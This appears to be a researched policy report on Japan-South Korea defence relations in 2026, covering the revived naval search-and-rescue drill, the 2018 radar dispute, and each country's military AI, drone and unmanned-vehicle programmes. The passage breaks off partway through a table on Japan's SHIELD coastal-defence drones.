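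Unmanned systems appeal to both governments because they let armed forces operate with fewer people. A destroyer needs a crew of a few hundred, whereas an unmanned boat can watch a stretch of sea for days with no one aboard. A border camera can operate day and night. In a war, a factory can replace a lost drone much faster than a navy can train new sailors.

However, uncrewed machines still need people to launch and repair them, watch their video and decide how to respond. A large drone that needs a pilot and several analysts on the ground may save few staff. The savings grow when one person can supervise many machines, which requires AI software to steer them and pick out what matters. *Assessing Japan's 2026 Defence White Paper*, from the Indian research institute IDSA, identifies a tension between automation and staffing in Japan's plans.

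The shortage of recruits gives each country a good reason to want AI and unmanned systems, but a weaker reason to develop them together, because either could build its own or buy American ones. Cooperation would have to offer a further benefit, such as lower costs or useful data.

### Where their interests diverge

Seoul has been more careful than Tokyo about appearing to side against China. In December 2025 Lee offered to mediate between China and Japan. On a later visit to China, he stayed out of the dispute and said that South Korea's relations with Tokyo and Beijing were equally important, according to DW. Still, in July 2026 South Korea's foreign minister joined his American and Japanese counterparts in expressing concern about a Chinese submarine's launch of a ballistic missile, as Jiji Press' *Japan, U.S., S. Korea Share Concerns over China Missile Launch* (2026) reports.

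The two governments also approach North Korea differently. Lee wants to reduce tension with it, but drones have already complicated this. Three South Korean civilians, along with an intelligence agency employee and two serving officers, allegedly flew drones into the North four times between September 2025 and January 2026. Lee expressed regret in April, and Kim Yo Jong, the North Korean leader's powerful sister, responded favourably the same day, according to ISW's *Korean Peninsula Update, April 7, 2026* (2026). Japan, meanwhile, has been acquiring long-range weapons. When it test-fired an American Tomahawk cruise missile in July, Kim Yo Jong threatened "additional military options".

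Lee's policy has also caused friction with Washington. In March 2026 his unification minister, Chung Dong-young, publicly named the town of Kusong as the site of a North Korean uranium enrichment plant. The United States then restricted some of the intelligence it shared about the North. In November Lee replaced Chung and the head of the spy agency, who had also favoured engagement, but Lee's chief of staff said the policy would not change, as Bahk reports in *Ex-Justice Minister Kang tapped as spy agency chief* (2026).

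Lee has nonetheless kept up military cooperation that annoys North Korea. ISW's *Korean Peninsula Update, June 16, 2026* describes South Korea's participation in nuclear deterrence talks and three-way statements as notable for that reason. Lee can defend rescue drills and exploratory talks about technology more easily than anything that looks like preparation for a war over Taiwan.

### How China and North Korea reacted

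Neither China nor North Korea appears to have commented publicly on the Yokosuka meeting, although both were criticising Japan's defence policy at the time. The day before the meeting, a Chinese defence ministry spokesman warned of a revival of Japanese militarism (CGTN, 2026). Four days after it, China's foreign ministry again criticised Japan's "remilitarization" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on February 3, 2026*, 2026).

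China had been readier to object two weeks earlier, when Japan signed a pact on military supplies with the Philippines. Asked about that pact, a Chinese spokesman recalled Japan's wartime invasion of the Philippines and said that cooperation between states should not target others, as Zhao reports in *China voices opposition against deals that target third parties* (2026). China may have held back over Yokosuka to avoid offending Seoul, or because a promise to hold talks seemed too minor to condemn.

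North Korea became more vocal later in the year. In July its state news agency, KCNA, attacked Japanese plans for unmanned submarines that could strike ships, according to Reuters' *North Korea state media says Japan overseas aggression is reality, not hypothetical* (2026). It also complained of increasingly overt "military collusion", which The Star's *Pyongyang blasts Seoul’s role in US war games* (2026) takes to include South Korea's ties with Japan. By Reuters' count (2026), North Korea issued at least seven statements against Japan's defence policy between the start of July and 11 August. Some of its criticism followed China's lead, with North Korean outlets amplifying Chinese attacks on Japan that spring, according to Sino-NK's *DPRK Media Review* (2026).

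### Arguments for and against

Before the Nara summit, Hardy-Chartrand thought regional tension gave Lee and Takaichi a further reason to strengthen relations, according to SpaceWar. Commentators in both countries welcomed the summit. The Korea Times editorial *Seoul, Tokyo look to future* (2026) praised its forward-looking tone, and a Japanese editorial, *Japan-South Korea Summit* (2026), called for more concrete cooperation to keep the relationship from slipping back. Experts cited by ANKASAM, a Turkish research centre, also wanted results in trade and defence rather than more gestures of friendship.

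Closer ties have brought some practical benefits. In April 2026, during the conflict over Iran, Koizumi thanked Ahn for the South Korean air force's help in transporting Japanese citizens (Japan Ministry of Defense, *Japan-ROK Defense Ministerial Video Conference*, 2026). The two governments can give each other this kind of help without agreeing about China.

The strongest objection in South Korea is that closer ties could draw the country into a conflict over Taiwan, or at least lead China to punish it economically, as it has punished Japan. Takaichi's remarks made this risk harder to dismiss. History is another obstacle. *Beyond Search and Rescue*, an analysis of the revived naval drill, finds that the two countries' strategic interests are converging but that the past "still casts a long shadow". Japan also has reason for caution, since a future South Korean government could reverse Lee's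 policy.

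## What is the naval search-and-rescue drill, and why did it stop for nine years?

SAREX is a search-and-rescue drill in which South Korean and Japanese warships practise helping a ship in trouble. The two navies stopped holding the drill after the radar incident of December 2018. Their governments never agreed on what had happened, but the navies held the drill again on 7 June 2026.

### From distress call to recovery

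A rescue at sea usually begins with a radio call or an automatic beacon that gives a ship's position. A coordination centre on land alerts vessels and aircraft close enough to help. By the time they arrive, anyone in a life raft has drifted. A raft drifting at 2 km an hour in an unknown direction could be anywhere in a circle of about 113 square kilometres after three hours, and about 450 after six. Rescuers use the wind and current to narrow this area, then divide it among themselves. One ship takes charge on the scene so that crews do not search one strip twice and miss another.

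Once rescuers find the survivors, a helicopter can lift a few of them at a time. A ship has room for many more but must lower a boat or come alongside, sometimes in rough seas. If the damaged ship is on fire, the rescuers may have to fight the fire too. A helicopter may take the worst injured to whichever ship has better medical facilities, even if that ship belongs to the other navy. This requires common radio frequencies and a deck team that can safely land a foreign helicopter. The plan for the 2026 drill covered much of this sequence, with a simulated ship in distress, a fire, emergency medical treatment, and helicopter landings and take-offs, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korea and Japan to Hold Naval Search and Rescue Exercise*.

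Navies that distrust each other often start with search-and-rescue drills because these are easy to agree on. Ships already have a duty under the law of the sea to help people in danger, so a drill creates no new commitment. Crews can follow international procedures that merchant sailors also use, without revealing how their weapons work. The drill involves no imaginary enemy that a third country could object to, and few politicians want to oppose practice in saving sailors. The American and Chinese navies also chose a search-and-rescue drill for their first joint exercise, in 2006.

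South Korea and Japan also practised rescues together outside SAREX. Regional branches of their coast guards have trained together since 2007, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korea-US-Japan Maritime Security Agencies Conduct First Joint Search and Rescue Exercise*. In June 2024 the US Coast Guard joined them for the first time, in a drill north of Japan's Tango Peninsula. Japan Coast Guard's *First-ever Joint Search and Rescue Exercise by Japan, the U.S. and Korea* (2024) describes the scenario as a collision between two vessels. The naval drill therefore mattered more as a sign that the two militaries were talking to each other than as rescue practice.

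### Ten exercises and a quarrel over a flag

The Korea Times' *S. Korea, Japan hold joint maritime search drills for 1st time* (2026) describes SAREX as a biennial exercise launched in 1999, but Jiji Press' *Japan, S. Korea Eyeing Joint Exercise in Early June* (2026) dates the two-year schedule only from 2003. The tenth exercise took place in December 2017, so the gap lasted about eight and a half years, which most reports round up to nine.

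The drill had continued despite earlier quarrels. The navies held it in 2013, for instance, the year after a South Korean president visited the disputed islets for the first time. The 2018 quarrel was different because it was between the navies themselves.

South Korea and Japan first fell out when South Korea asked the MSDF not to fly its Rising Sun ensign, the ordinary flag of Japanese warships, which many South Koreans associate with colonial rule. Shephard Media's *Japan rebukes S. Korea for weapons radar lock on military aircraft* records that Japan cancelled its plans to attend a fleet review off the South Korean island of Jeju in October 2018. Asia Business Daily therefore cannot be right that the drills ended partly because a Japanese ship displayed the flag there.

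### What happened on 20 December 2018

On 20 December 2018, the South Korean destroyer *Gwanggaeto the Great* was searching for a North Korean fishing boat in distress. At about 3 p.m., a Japanese P-1 patrol aircraft on a surveillance flight came across the destroyer off the Noto Peninsula, on Japan's west coast. Japan's Ministry of Defense said in *Regarding the incident of an ROK naval vessel directing its fire-control radar* (2019) that the destroyer then aimed its fire-control radar at the aircraft. South Korea denied this and said the aircraft had flown threateningly low near the ship.

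Warships carry different radars for finding objects and for aiming weapons at them. A search radar rotates, so its beam sweeps past an aircraft at regular intervals and the aircraft's receiver picks up a pulse each time. A fire-control radar stays pointed at one target and measures its position and speed precisely enough to aim a missile or gun. The receiver then picks up a strong, continuous signal, as Japan's Ministry of Defense explains with diagrams in *MOD's final statement regarding the incident of an ROK naval vessel* (2019). Pointing this radar at an aircraft does no damage, but a ship also does this immediately before firing, so the aircraft's crew cannot know whether the ship is about to fire.

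Japan made its accusation public the next day. South Korea published its own account on 24 December, and Japan's Ministry of Defense replied a day later that the account included misunderstandings. On 28 December Japan released 13 minutes of video filmed from the P-1. Takeshi Iwaya, then Japan's defence minister, said he wanted to show the Japanese public that the SDF had acted properly, according to The Japan Times (2018). Naval Today's *Japan releases footage of South Korean destroyer's radar lock-on* reports that the crew call the destroyer three times in the footage, asking in English what it is doing. The video is good evidence that the crew believed the radar was on them, but it cannot prove that it was, because a camera does not record radar waves.

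South Korea had released its own video by 4 January 2019 and demanded that Japan "stop distorting facts" and apologise for the low flight. On 21 January Japan published what it called its final statement, with two recordings of radar signals converted into sound. One is the intermittent signal of a search radar, and the other is the continuous signal that Japan attributed to the destroyer's fire-control radar. Japan's Ministry of Defense had altered parts of the recordings to protect secret information.

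Outsiders can hear the difference between the two recordings, but to establish which radar produced the continuous signal, they would need to compare the original data with the technical characteristics of the destroyer's radar. Japan asked for those details on 14 January, as a matter of reciprocity, and South Korea refused. A South Korean spokesperson called the proposal "extremely rude", according to The Maritime Executive. Japan published more evidence for its accusation than South Korea did for its denial, but the refusal does not show that Japan was right, because any navy would hesitate to share details that could help someone jam its radar.

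Both accusations could have been true, so evidence about how low the aircraft flew could not settle whether the destroyer had aimed its radar at it.

Two days after Japan's final statement, South Korea said another Japanese patrol aircraft had made a threatening pass near Ieodo, a submerged rock south of Jeju. It said the aircraft had flown within about 550 metres of a South Korean naval vessel, at a height of 60 to 70 metres. South Korea's defence ministry called this "an apparent provocation", according to Defense News (2019).

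### A settlement without agreed facts

The two navies had some contact before the governments settled the dispute. In November 2022 South Korea sent a supply ship to a Japanese fleet review, the first it had attended in seven years, as Asia Business Daily's *Japan Self-Defense Forces "No Discussion of Patrol Aircraft Issue"* reports. In June 2023 the defence ministers met in Singapore and told their officials to work out how to prevent another such encounter, a task that took a year.

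On 1 June 2024 their successors, Shin Won-sik of South Korea and Minoru Kihara of Japan, confirmed the result, again in Singapore. It was a statement of intent on how the two navies would behave when they met in peacetime, according to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Extraordinary Press Conference by Defense Minister Kihara in Singapore* (2024). Their ships and aircraft would keep a safe distance and comply with the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES), a set of rules that many Pacific navies have adopted.

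CUES is not legally binding, and in its 2019 statement Japan's Ministry of Defense described aiming a fire-control radar only as something "a commander might avoid". Asia Business Daily's *Resolution of Korea-Japan Patrol Aircraft Conflict* therefore overstates the code when it says that CUES prohibits simulated attacks, including the aiming of such radars. The settlement's main addition was the two navies' promise to each other to follow the code.

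Neither government had to admit anything. Kihara said Japan's position on the facts had not changed, while Shin said the safety of South Korean vessels had been ensured, according to Arab News. News reports still reflect the disagreement. In its June 2026 article on the drill, The Korea Times attributes the suspension to an unusually low pass by a Japanese aircraft, whereas Jiji Press attributes it to a South Korean warship's use of its radar. Leaving the facts unresolved was probably the only way to reach a settlement, because five years of argument had produced no new evidence that either side would accept.

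Defence talks and exchanges between senior officers resumed quickly, in July 2024, according to Japan's Ministry of Defense's *Japan-ROK Defense Ministers' Meeting* (2024). That November, one Japanese and three South Korean ships practised manoeuvres and communications south of Japan's Kii Peninsula, according to the Japan Maritime Self-Defense Force's *Japan-Republic of Korea Goodwill Exercise* (2024). The 2026 drill was the first SAREX since 2017, but the two navies had already trained together without a third country in 2024.

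The radar dispute explains only part of the interruption. After the settlement, the navies took more than a year to schedule a new SAREX for November 2025, and South Korea then withdrew during the refuelling dispute. A Japanese defence official had called the planned drill "a symbol of strengthened cooperation", according to Asia News Network. That symbolism also made cancelling it an obvious way for South Korea to show displeasure.

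### The exercise of 7 June 2026

The MSDF sent the destroyer *Kongo* and an SH-60K helicopter, and the South Korean navy sent the landing ship *Cheon Ja Bong*. The *Kongo* is a 7,250-ton warship with the American Aegis air-defence system, which is far more than a rescue requires. The 4,900-ton *Cheon Ja Bong* was a more natural choice because it has a large flight deck, and a South Korean navy photograph shows the Japanese helicopter practising landings on it.

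South Korea's navy gave the drill's location as international waters southeast of Jeju, while the Japan Maritime Self-Defense Force's *Japan-ROK Search and Rescue Bilateral Exercise* (2026) gives it as west of Japan's Goto Islands. Both descriptions fit the same stretch of sea.

The Japanese announcement lists four activities: search and rescue, helicopter landings on the other navy's ship, a photo session, and a "LINKEX", in which ships practise exchanging data electronically. Naval News' *Japan And South Korea Resume SAREX After Nine-Year Hiatus* (2026) notes that the data exchange and helicopter landings are useful for wider maritime security as well as disaster relief, so the exercise was a little more military than its name suggests. The MSDF's first stated aim was to improve its tactical skills, and it presented the drill as part of Japan's "Free and Open Indo-Pacific" policy. South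 Korea's navy spoke of accidents near the Korean Peninsula.

Neither navy listed an unmanned system among the participants, so the drill was not an early result of the ministers' promise to discuss such systems. Five days later the same two ships began an exercise in the western Pacific with Italy, Singapore and the Philippines. Japan's Ministry of Defense said it included training in how to deal with drones, which is practice in defending against unmanned systems rather than operating them together.

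No protest in South Korea against the drill or the MSDF's flag appears to have made the news. The location may have helped, since the ships met on the open sea rather than in a South Korean port, where the flag would have been much more visible. Ahn had told Koizumi in Singapore on 30 May that resuming the exercise had "both symbolic and declarative significance".

### After the drill

Ahn and Koizumi agreed in January to revive the drills and announced the date in May, and the navies held the exercise three weeks before the ministers met in Seoul on 28 June. At that meeting the ministers welcomed the completed drill, as News On Japan's *Japan and South Korea Agree to Strengthen AI and Training* reports. Some later reports put these events in the wrong order. AsiaOne's *South Korea, Japan reaffirm denuclearisation goal, closer defence ties* (2026), published the day of the meeting, reported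 that the ministers had agreed there to revive the drills.

The ministers' new commitment on 28 June was to develop the exercise further. *South Korea, Japan agree to deepen defense ties* (Yu, 2026) quotes the joint statement's commitment to training for "various maritime accident scenarios". The June drill had already combined a ship in distress with a fire and casualties, so the navies could now add, for example, a collision or a sinking ferry. In that passage, the ministers did not name any new scenarios or set a date for the next exercise. If the navies go back to holding it every two years, the next one will be in 2028.

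## What military AI and unmanned systems is South Korea building?

South Korea plans to buy tens of thousands of small drones, and its companies are developing robot vehicles, pilotless aircraft and AI software for commanders. At the end of 2026, most of the advanced systems were still prototypes or plans. The country's arms and electronics industries are well able to build such machines, but South Korea has more trouble getting military data to the companies that need it and buying their products before the technology is out of date.

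### The ministry's "AI transformation"

The Ministry of National Defense calls its policy "defence AX", short for AI transformation. The ministry's *Preparing for the future battlefield through innovation and cooperation* (2025) sets out a plan to start with office work, computing infrastructure and training specialists. The ministry would later add two software systems, an "AI policy staff" to support the minister and an "AI combat staff" to assist commanders in the field.

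On 2 January 2026 the ministry put this work, previously scattered across several departments, under a new assistant vice minister. The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of National Defense Establishes Assistant Vice Minister to Oversee AI* lists four bureaus under this official. One of them, the Defense Artificial Intelligence Planning Bureau, makes AI policy and oversees the collection and use of data. The change came four weeks before the Yokosuka meeting, so Japanese officials had an obvious counterpart for the talks the ministers promised.

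The ministry also answers to a presidential committee on AI. The committee's *Republic of Korea AI Action Plan* (2026) contains 326 recommendations and gives the defence ministry the lead on 23 of them. Among other things, the committee wants a chief AI officer for defence and a faster way to buy AI.

On 12 October Kang Shin-chul, who had replaced Ahn as defence minister, opened the first of five planned research hubs, as Jhoo (2026) reports in *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems*. At this hub in Pangyo, south of Seoul, the ministry and Ajou University will train humanoid and many-legged robots to clear mines, dispose of bombs and detect dangerous chemicals. The hub in central Seoul will develop command software using classified data, and the one in Daejeon will work on AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks. The ministry also plans a hub in Busan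 for maritime logistics and one in southern Seoul for software that recognises targets for the air force.

All this is still a small part of defence spending. Chen's *South Korea Boosts 2026 Defense Budget, Ramps Up Munitions Procurement* reports that parliament approved 65.8 trillion won for defence in 2026. On 2 December 2026 it passed a defence budget of 72.6 trillion won (about $55 billion) for 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *2027 defense budget to rise 7.3%, surpassing 70 tr-won mark* (2026). The official increase of 7.3% implies a 2026 base of about 67.7 trillion won, so the 2026 total presumably grew after parliament first approved it.

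The defence ministry's budget proposal for 2027 included 772.7 billion won for AI-based systems and manned-unmanned teaming, about 1% of the budget and 55.5% more than in 2026, according to MLex's *South Korean defense ministry to spend 55% more on AI, new tech* (2026). The ministry requested more than four times as much, 3.3 trillion won, for its new KF-21 fighter, according to Arthur's *South Korea supercharges defense budget to record levels* (2026). Total AI spending is probably higher, because software inside other weapons may not be labelled as AI. MLex's *South Korea eyes sharp rise in funding for AI projects* (2025) found that the ministry had not fully broken down its AI activities in the previous year's proposal.

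### Getting military data to companies

To recognise a tank from the air, an AI model needs many labelled pictures of tanks, taken from the heights and angles at which a drone would see them. The armed forces have such pictures, but companies can rarely use them. Naver Cloud, part of South Korea's largest search company, described the problem to officers and officials in September 2026. According to Inews24's *왜 네이버가 국방에?* (2026), military data is stored in systems that often cannot exchange it, and companies use artificial data or public data from abroad instead. Models trained this way may be less safe and perform worse in the field. Naver Cloud has an interest in this diagnosis because it wants to sell AI to the military, but the ministry is also spending money on the problem.

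The armed forces deliberately run separate closed networks for administration, battlefield systems and weapons research, each with its own data centres and AI computers. This makes it harder for an intruder to get from one network to the next, but one network can run short of processors while those on another sit idle.

In October 2026 the ministry began planning a Defence AI Data Centre, which would pool the processors and assign them to whichever network needed them. Kang Seong-jeon's *육·해·공에 흩어진 GPU 통합* (2026) also describes a "data hub" to collect and clean the services' data, and secure zones for work with secret material. The ministry would link these zones to civilian research hubs. It expects to settle the site and cost when it finishes the plan in the second half of 2027.

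A smaller project should produce results sooner. The ministry is buying a platform on which developers can train and run AI using data classified up to the level of military secrets. The project has a budget of about 21.4 billion won and should take about 15 months after the contract is signed, according to Kang's *군사비밀 데이터도 AI 학습에 활용* (2026).

As a compromise, Naver Cloud proposes to partly train a model outside the military networks, using public and unclassified data. Its engineers would then take the model and their tools inside and finish the training with classified data, which would stay on those networks. The finished model would probably have to stay there too, since models can memorise parts of their training data.

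The ministry also wants what it calls "sovereign AI", meaning AI that South Korea can build and run without relying on foreign suppliers. Oh Dong-ryong (2026), in *국방부, '소버린 AI'·국방AI법으로 신뢰 기반 구축 나선다*, reports that the ministry plans a Defence AI Act to accompany it. If even South Korean companies need special zones and a new platform to access this data, a Japanese partner would find it much harder to get access.

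### How manned-unmanned teaming works

In manned-unmanned teaming, crewed and uncrewed vehicles operate together under one command. The uncrewed vehicles usually go where the danger is greatest, while people direct them from further back.

A group of companies led by Samsung SDS, an information-technology firm, is developing a military phone that can control several makes of drone at once. Soldiers now need different equipment for each make. The phone is one of 20 projects in AX Sprint, a programme to adapt civilian AI for the armed forces quickly. The government is putting 40 billion won into these projects by 2027, according to Kim Kwan-yong (2026), in *Launching Drones via Tactical Phones and Conducting Joint Operations with AI Interpretation*.

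An armoured platoon could use two drones to see what is behind a ridge. A soldier in one of the vehicles would mark the area on the phone and send the drones, which would film the far slope and report their positions. Software would then mark any shape in the video that resembles a vehicle. Another AX Sprint project is meant to turn drone footage into a three-dimensional map as it arrives, so the platoon could see whether the possible vehicle has a clear view of the road.

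The ministry wants AI to eventually pass such findings to the commander and propose a response based on how the enemy has been attacking. The software would select what to show and recommend, and the commander would look at the picture and decide whether to send a drone closer, move the vehicles or open fire. If the software mistakes a tractor for a tank, a commander who opens fire without taking a minute to check the picture may kill a farmer.

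Development of the phone began in August 2026, and the ministry plans to test the results in military units before issuing them widely. The phone itself is the least risky part, because Samsung companies have supplied a military version to the US Army since 2018. AI that recommends a response is a longer-term aim.

The ministry wants to go further. Its *Defense Innovation 4.0*, a plan from the previous government, describes three stages of teaming: remote control, then trials of automation, and finally wider semi-automation leading to "full automation". The platoon's drones would be somewhere between the first two stages.

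### On land

The unmanned vehicle closest to service is Hanwha Aerospace's Arion-SMET, a small wheeled vehicle that can carry supplies or evacuate the wounded. Hanwha demonstrated it in Romania in May 2026 as part of a manned-unmanned team, and in July the South Korean military selected it as its multipurpose unmanned vehicle. The first phase of the programme has a budget of 49.6 billion won, and the military is planning a second worth 500 billion. Hanwha is targeting 2035 for fully autonomous missions.

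The government's September budget proposal then cut nearly all the money for 2027, before parliament made its changes. The Defense Acquisition Program Administration (DAPA), the government's arms-buying agency, gave its budget figures to an opposition lawmaker, and Financial News published them in *Homegrown Unmanned Systems Neglected* (2026).

| Project | DAPA's request for 2027 (billion won) | Government's proposal (billion won) | Share of request |
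|---|---|---|---|
| Multipurpose unmanned vehicle | 8.8 | 0.35 | 4% |
| Drones for watching the coast | 43.4 | 0.24 | Under 1% |
| Drones that fire rifles | 10.3 | 4.3 | 42% |
| Medium-range loitering munitions from abroad | 40.3 | 38.4 | 95% |

Financial News presents the cuts as neglect of South Korean industry, but it also reports that the two drone projects fell behind because the aircraft failed to meet performance requirements. Budgeting to buy a coastal drone that has not passed its tests makes little sense. But performance problems do not explain the cut to the Arion-SMET, which had just won its competition.

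Hyundai Rotem is designing a tank with AI-based command and fire control that would work with unmanned vehicles, and expects to develop it in the early to mid-2030s. Hanwha expected to complete the K9A2, a self-loading howitzer with a crew of three or fewer, in 2026. Its successor, the K9A3, should be able to fire 80 km and eventually operate with no crew. Hanwha is aiming for the mid-2030s, as Kim Bo-kyoung (2026) reports in *Defense companies accelerate developing systems integrating manned, unmanned weapons*.

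### In the air and at sea

Korean Air, which makes military aircraft as well as running an airline, has built LOWUS, a pilotless jet that is hard to see on radar. It is a demonstrator for missions alongside crewed fighters. By 2027 it is due to fly in formation with a KA-1, a propeller aircraft, which is a much easier test than combat beside a fast jet. Bizhankook notes that LOWUS's engine comes from Ukraine. Korea Aerospace Industries, which makes the KF-21 fighter, is working on the data links that would let fighters, helicopters and drones operate together.

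Korean Air has also unveiled an attack drone that uses image recognition to identify and strike targets autonomously. If it works as described, it would be an autonomous weapon system. The unveiling does not mean that the military will buy it.

The ministry has made a firmer commitment to K-LUCAS, a long-range loitering munition for strategic strikes and attacks on air defences. The name echoes the American LUCAS, a copy of the Iranian Shahed drone that costs between $10,000 and $55,000, according to Janes. South Korea would have to build K-LUCAS for close to that price to use it in large numbers. The 2027 proposal would also fund the MUAV, a large, expensive drone for medium-altitude reconnaissance.

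Under a plan called Navy Sea GHOST, the navy intends to combine crewed warships with unmanned boats, submarines and aircraft. In 2024 DAPA picked the defence company LIG Nex1 to develop an unmanned boat for reconnaissance. Unmanned craft could also hunt mines without risking a crew. In 2022 the ministry planned trials that included autonomous mine detection, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Defense Minister Lee Jong-seop*. In the same round of trials, the marines were to test landings in which robots cleared obstacles for crewed amphibious vehicles.

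### Half a million "drone warriors"

The ministry is moving much faster with small drones. In September 2025 it chose the army's 36th Infantry Division as the first unit to test a plan to teach all service members to fly them, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Training 500,000 Drone Warriors... First Drone Demonstration Unit Designated*. The ministry's 2026 budget proposal set aside 20.5 billion won for commercial training drones and instructors. The target of 500,000 operators is larger than the active force, but new conscripts arrive every month, and those who leave take the skill into the reserves.

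Ahn announced the full policy on 26 June 2026, two days before he received Koizumi in Seoul. He wanted soldiers to treat a drone as a "second personal weapon". The ministry would buy more than 20,000 cheap, expendable drones for reconnaissance and attack, along with AI-coordinated drone swarms. It would also buy about 60,000 training drones (Jeon, 2026, *S. Korea to field 20,000 drones, train 500,000 'drone warriors'*).

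Ahn told reporters that the military would produce 110,000 drones by 2029, but the ministry later revised this to about 60,000, including around 11,000 in 2026. *SKorea Says to Train 500,000 'Drone Warriors' to Counter NKorea* (2026), a Reuters report published by Asharq Al-Awsat, describes these as drones for deployment across the services. They are probably the same 60,000 that Jeon describes as training drones. If so, most of the new drones are for teaching people to fly, and the number meant for combat is much smaller than the total. Conscripts who can fly a training drone would also need practice against jamming before being much use in a war.

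The policy also breaks up the Drone Operations Command, which had controlled the military's main drone units. Prosecutors accused former president Yoon of using a drone incursion into North Korea to create a pretext for martial law, and in June 2026 a court sentenced him to 30 years in prison over the incursion. The army, navy, air force and marines will operate their own drones, while a new Defense Drone Headquarters will handle development and help with purchasing.

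### Watching the border

South Korea already guards its border with the North using fences, sensors and cameras, but soldiers still have to watch the screens. In February 2021 a North Korean man swam ashore on the east coast and walked inland. Military cameras filmed him several times and the system raised two alarms, which the soldier on duty dismissed. Animals and wind set off so many false alarms that guards learn to ignore them.

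AI could reduce the number of alarms each guard has to check by distinguishing people from deer. The ministry's 2026 proposal included 6.1 billion won for AI-based camera surveillance, according to The Asia Business Daily, and Arthur reports an increase for AI and unmanned ground monitoring in 2027. This software only detects and classifies, so soldiers would still decide how to respond to an intruder. But if it wrongly labels a crawling man as an animal, the guard may never see the picture.

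Cameras on the ground are of limited use against small drones. The ministry plans to put counter-drone systems along the border first, with commercial equipment entering service from 2027. Lasers and high-power microwave weapons would follow.

### Slow buying and Chinese parts

According to the AI Action Plan, a new AI model may be out of date within three to six months, while a traditional weapons programme takes more than ten years. An army that fixed its software requirements at the start would therefore receive software at least twenty generations old. Kim Hong-cheol, the ministry official in charge of defence policy, said procurement "can no longer rely on traditional approaches", according to Inside Unmanned Systems (*South Korea to Acquire 20,000 Low-Cost Systems and Fast-Track K-Lucas Loitering Munition*).

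The ministry wants a law that would let it test commercial drones under military conditions and issue them after a simpler certification. The presidential committee has discussed letting companies propose AI weapons, according to Digital Today's *National AI Strategy Committee holds defense AX meeting at Hanwha Aerospace*. Both changes should save time for products that already work, but they would not help a coastal drone that fails its tests. A simpler certification might also allow a bad drone to pass.

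Many small drones depend on Chinese parts. China could stop supplying these parts, and they might contain hidden weaknesses. Ahn promised to use only components made in South Korea. To make that affordable, the ministry plans to standardise batteries and other parts, develop standard munitions for drones, and buy enough to keep manufacturers in business. The promise will be hard to keep completely, because even a motor built in South Korea may contain magnets made with Chinese rare earths.

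### What South Korea could offer a partner

South Korea's greatest strength is manufacturing weapons quickly and in quantity. Hanwha has exported more than 1,200 K9 howitzers to 11 countries, and Korea Aerospace Industries has exported 236 aircraft. South Korea also has companies that train their own large AI models. Two of them, Naver and NC AI, which grew out of a video-game company, have turned to the military market, as Lee (2026) reports in *AI model rivalry expands into defense sector*. Naver Cloud said in September that it was testing AI control on real drones and that the tests seemed to be going well, but it would not name the aircraft or give a schedule. The ministry plans to open military training grounds to give drone companies somewhere to fly.

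South Korea has gaps in components and combat experience. LOWUS uses a Ukrainian engine, and the army has bought 180 Polish Warmate loitering munitions and will also buy medium-range ones from abroad. The ministry is funding work on aircraft engines and semiconductors to reduce this dependence. South Korea has far less data from real drone warfare than Ukraine or Russia, and much of that data is on networks that its companies struggle to access.

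A partner with good engines, sensors or batteries could therefore be useful, but the ministry has not made clear how open it is to one. The June drone policy includes cooperation with allied countries on supply chains, yet at the same briefing Ahn promised entirely South Korean components, which would rule out Japanese parts.

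## What military AI and unmanned systems is Japan building?

Japan plans to defend its coasts with large numbers of aerial drones, unmanned boats and underwater vehicles, and to give its commanders AI that helps them choose targets. It wants the first of these systems within about two years, so it is buying many of them from foreign manufacturers while it tries to build up its own industry. In early December 2026 the government was still finishing the security documents that will set the scale of the plans.

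### The AI policy of 2024 and what followed

In July 2024 Japan's Ministry of Defense published its first basic policy on AI. The ministry chose seven priority fields: detecting and identifying targets, gathering and analysing information, command and control, logistics, unmanned systems, cybersecurity, and office work. It wanted AI partly because Japan's population is shrinking. It described AI as a support for human judgement and said people had to remain involved.

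Japan's Ministry of Defense still uses the same seven fields, but AI has become much more important in its plans. The defence plans of 2022 included unmanned systems, but not AI, among the seven areas that Japan most wanted to strengthen. In August 2026 the ministry put AI first and unmanned systems second among nine priorities in its budget request for fiscal year 2027 (April 2027 to March 2028). It has also added a review process for AI-enabled equipment and, in July 2025, a strategy for the communications networks that military AI needs.

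Japan's Ministry of Defense states its ambition most clearly in *Direction of Defense Capability Transformation (2)*, a set of slides from March 2026. The ministry wants to become the organisation that makes "the most effective use of unmanned assets in the world". This is a bold aim, since Japan's forces were still testing many of their unmanned systems.

### Security documents still in draft

Three documents guide Japan's defence policy: the National Security Strategy, the National Defense Strategy and the Defense Buildup Program, a five-year spending plan. The current versions date from December 2022. Takaichi's government decided to replace them years ahead of schedule because Japan's security environment was worsening, according to Brookings' *Japan's national security*. The new versions were still unfinished on 4 December 2026. The government hoped to complete them by 18 December, after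 an expert panel reported the week before, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV.

Information about their content comes from leaks. The Japanese news agency Kyodo reported in September that full use of AI would be central to efforts to strengthen Japan's defence, according to 新浪军事's *日本拟修改安保三文件强调AI运用* (2026). 香港中通社's *日本未來5年擬購5.2萬台無人裝備* (2026), a Hong Kong news agency's summary of another Kyodo report, gives figures from the draft spending plan. Japan would buy about 52,000 unmanned systems in fiscal years 2027 to 2031. It would spend about 7 trillion yen on AI and unmanned systems, six times as much as under the current plan.

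Most of the 52,000 would be aerial drones, including about 10,000 long-range attack drones, 1,300 anti-ship drones and 7,500 for intelligence and surveillance. Japan would also acquire about 200 underwater vehicles that could lay mines or launch long-range missiles. These numbers could still change, and parliament approves funding for the five-year plan one year at a time.

In November, *(Update) Japan to Feature Denial Capabilities in Security Documents* (2026) also indicated that the new documents would emphasise denial, which means making an attack so likely to fail that the enemy does not try it. Defending a coast with thousands of drones would serve that purpose.

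### How SHIELD would stop a landing

SHIELD stands for Synchronized, Hybrid, Integrated and Enhanced Littoral Defense. Under this plan, Japan would use many cheap unmanned vehicles in the air, on the water and underwater to stop an invasion force before or just after it landed. The ministry was impressed by Ukraine's use of large numbers of inexpensive drones to destroy Russian ships and bombers.

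The Japanese Ministry of Defense's overview of the fiscal 2026 budget, *Progress and Budget in Fundamental Reinforcement of Defense Capabilities* (2026), describes ten types of vehicle for SHIELD. It lists the ranges of some types only as short, medium or long, and gives no range for the others.

| Vehicle | Service | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-ship drone | Air | Attack ships at long range |
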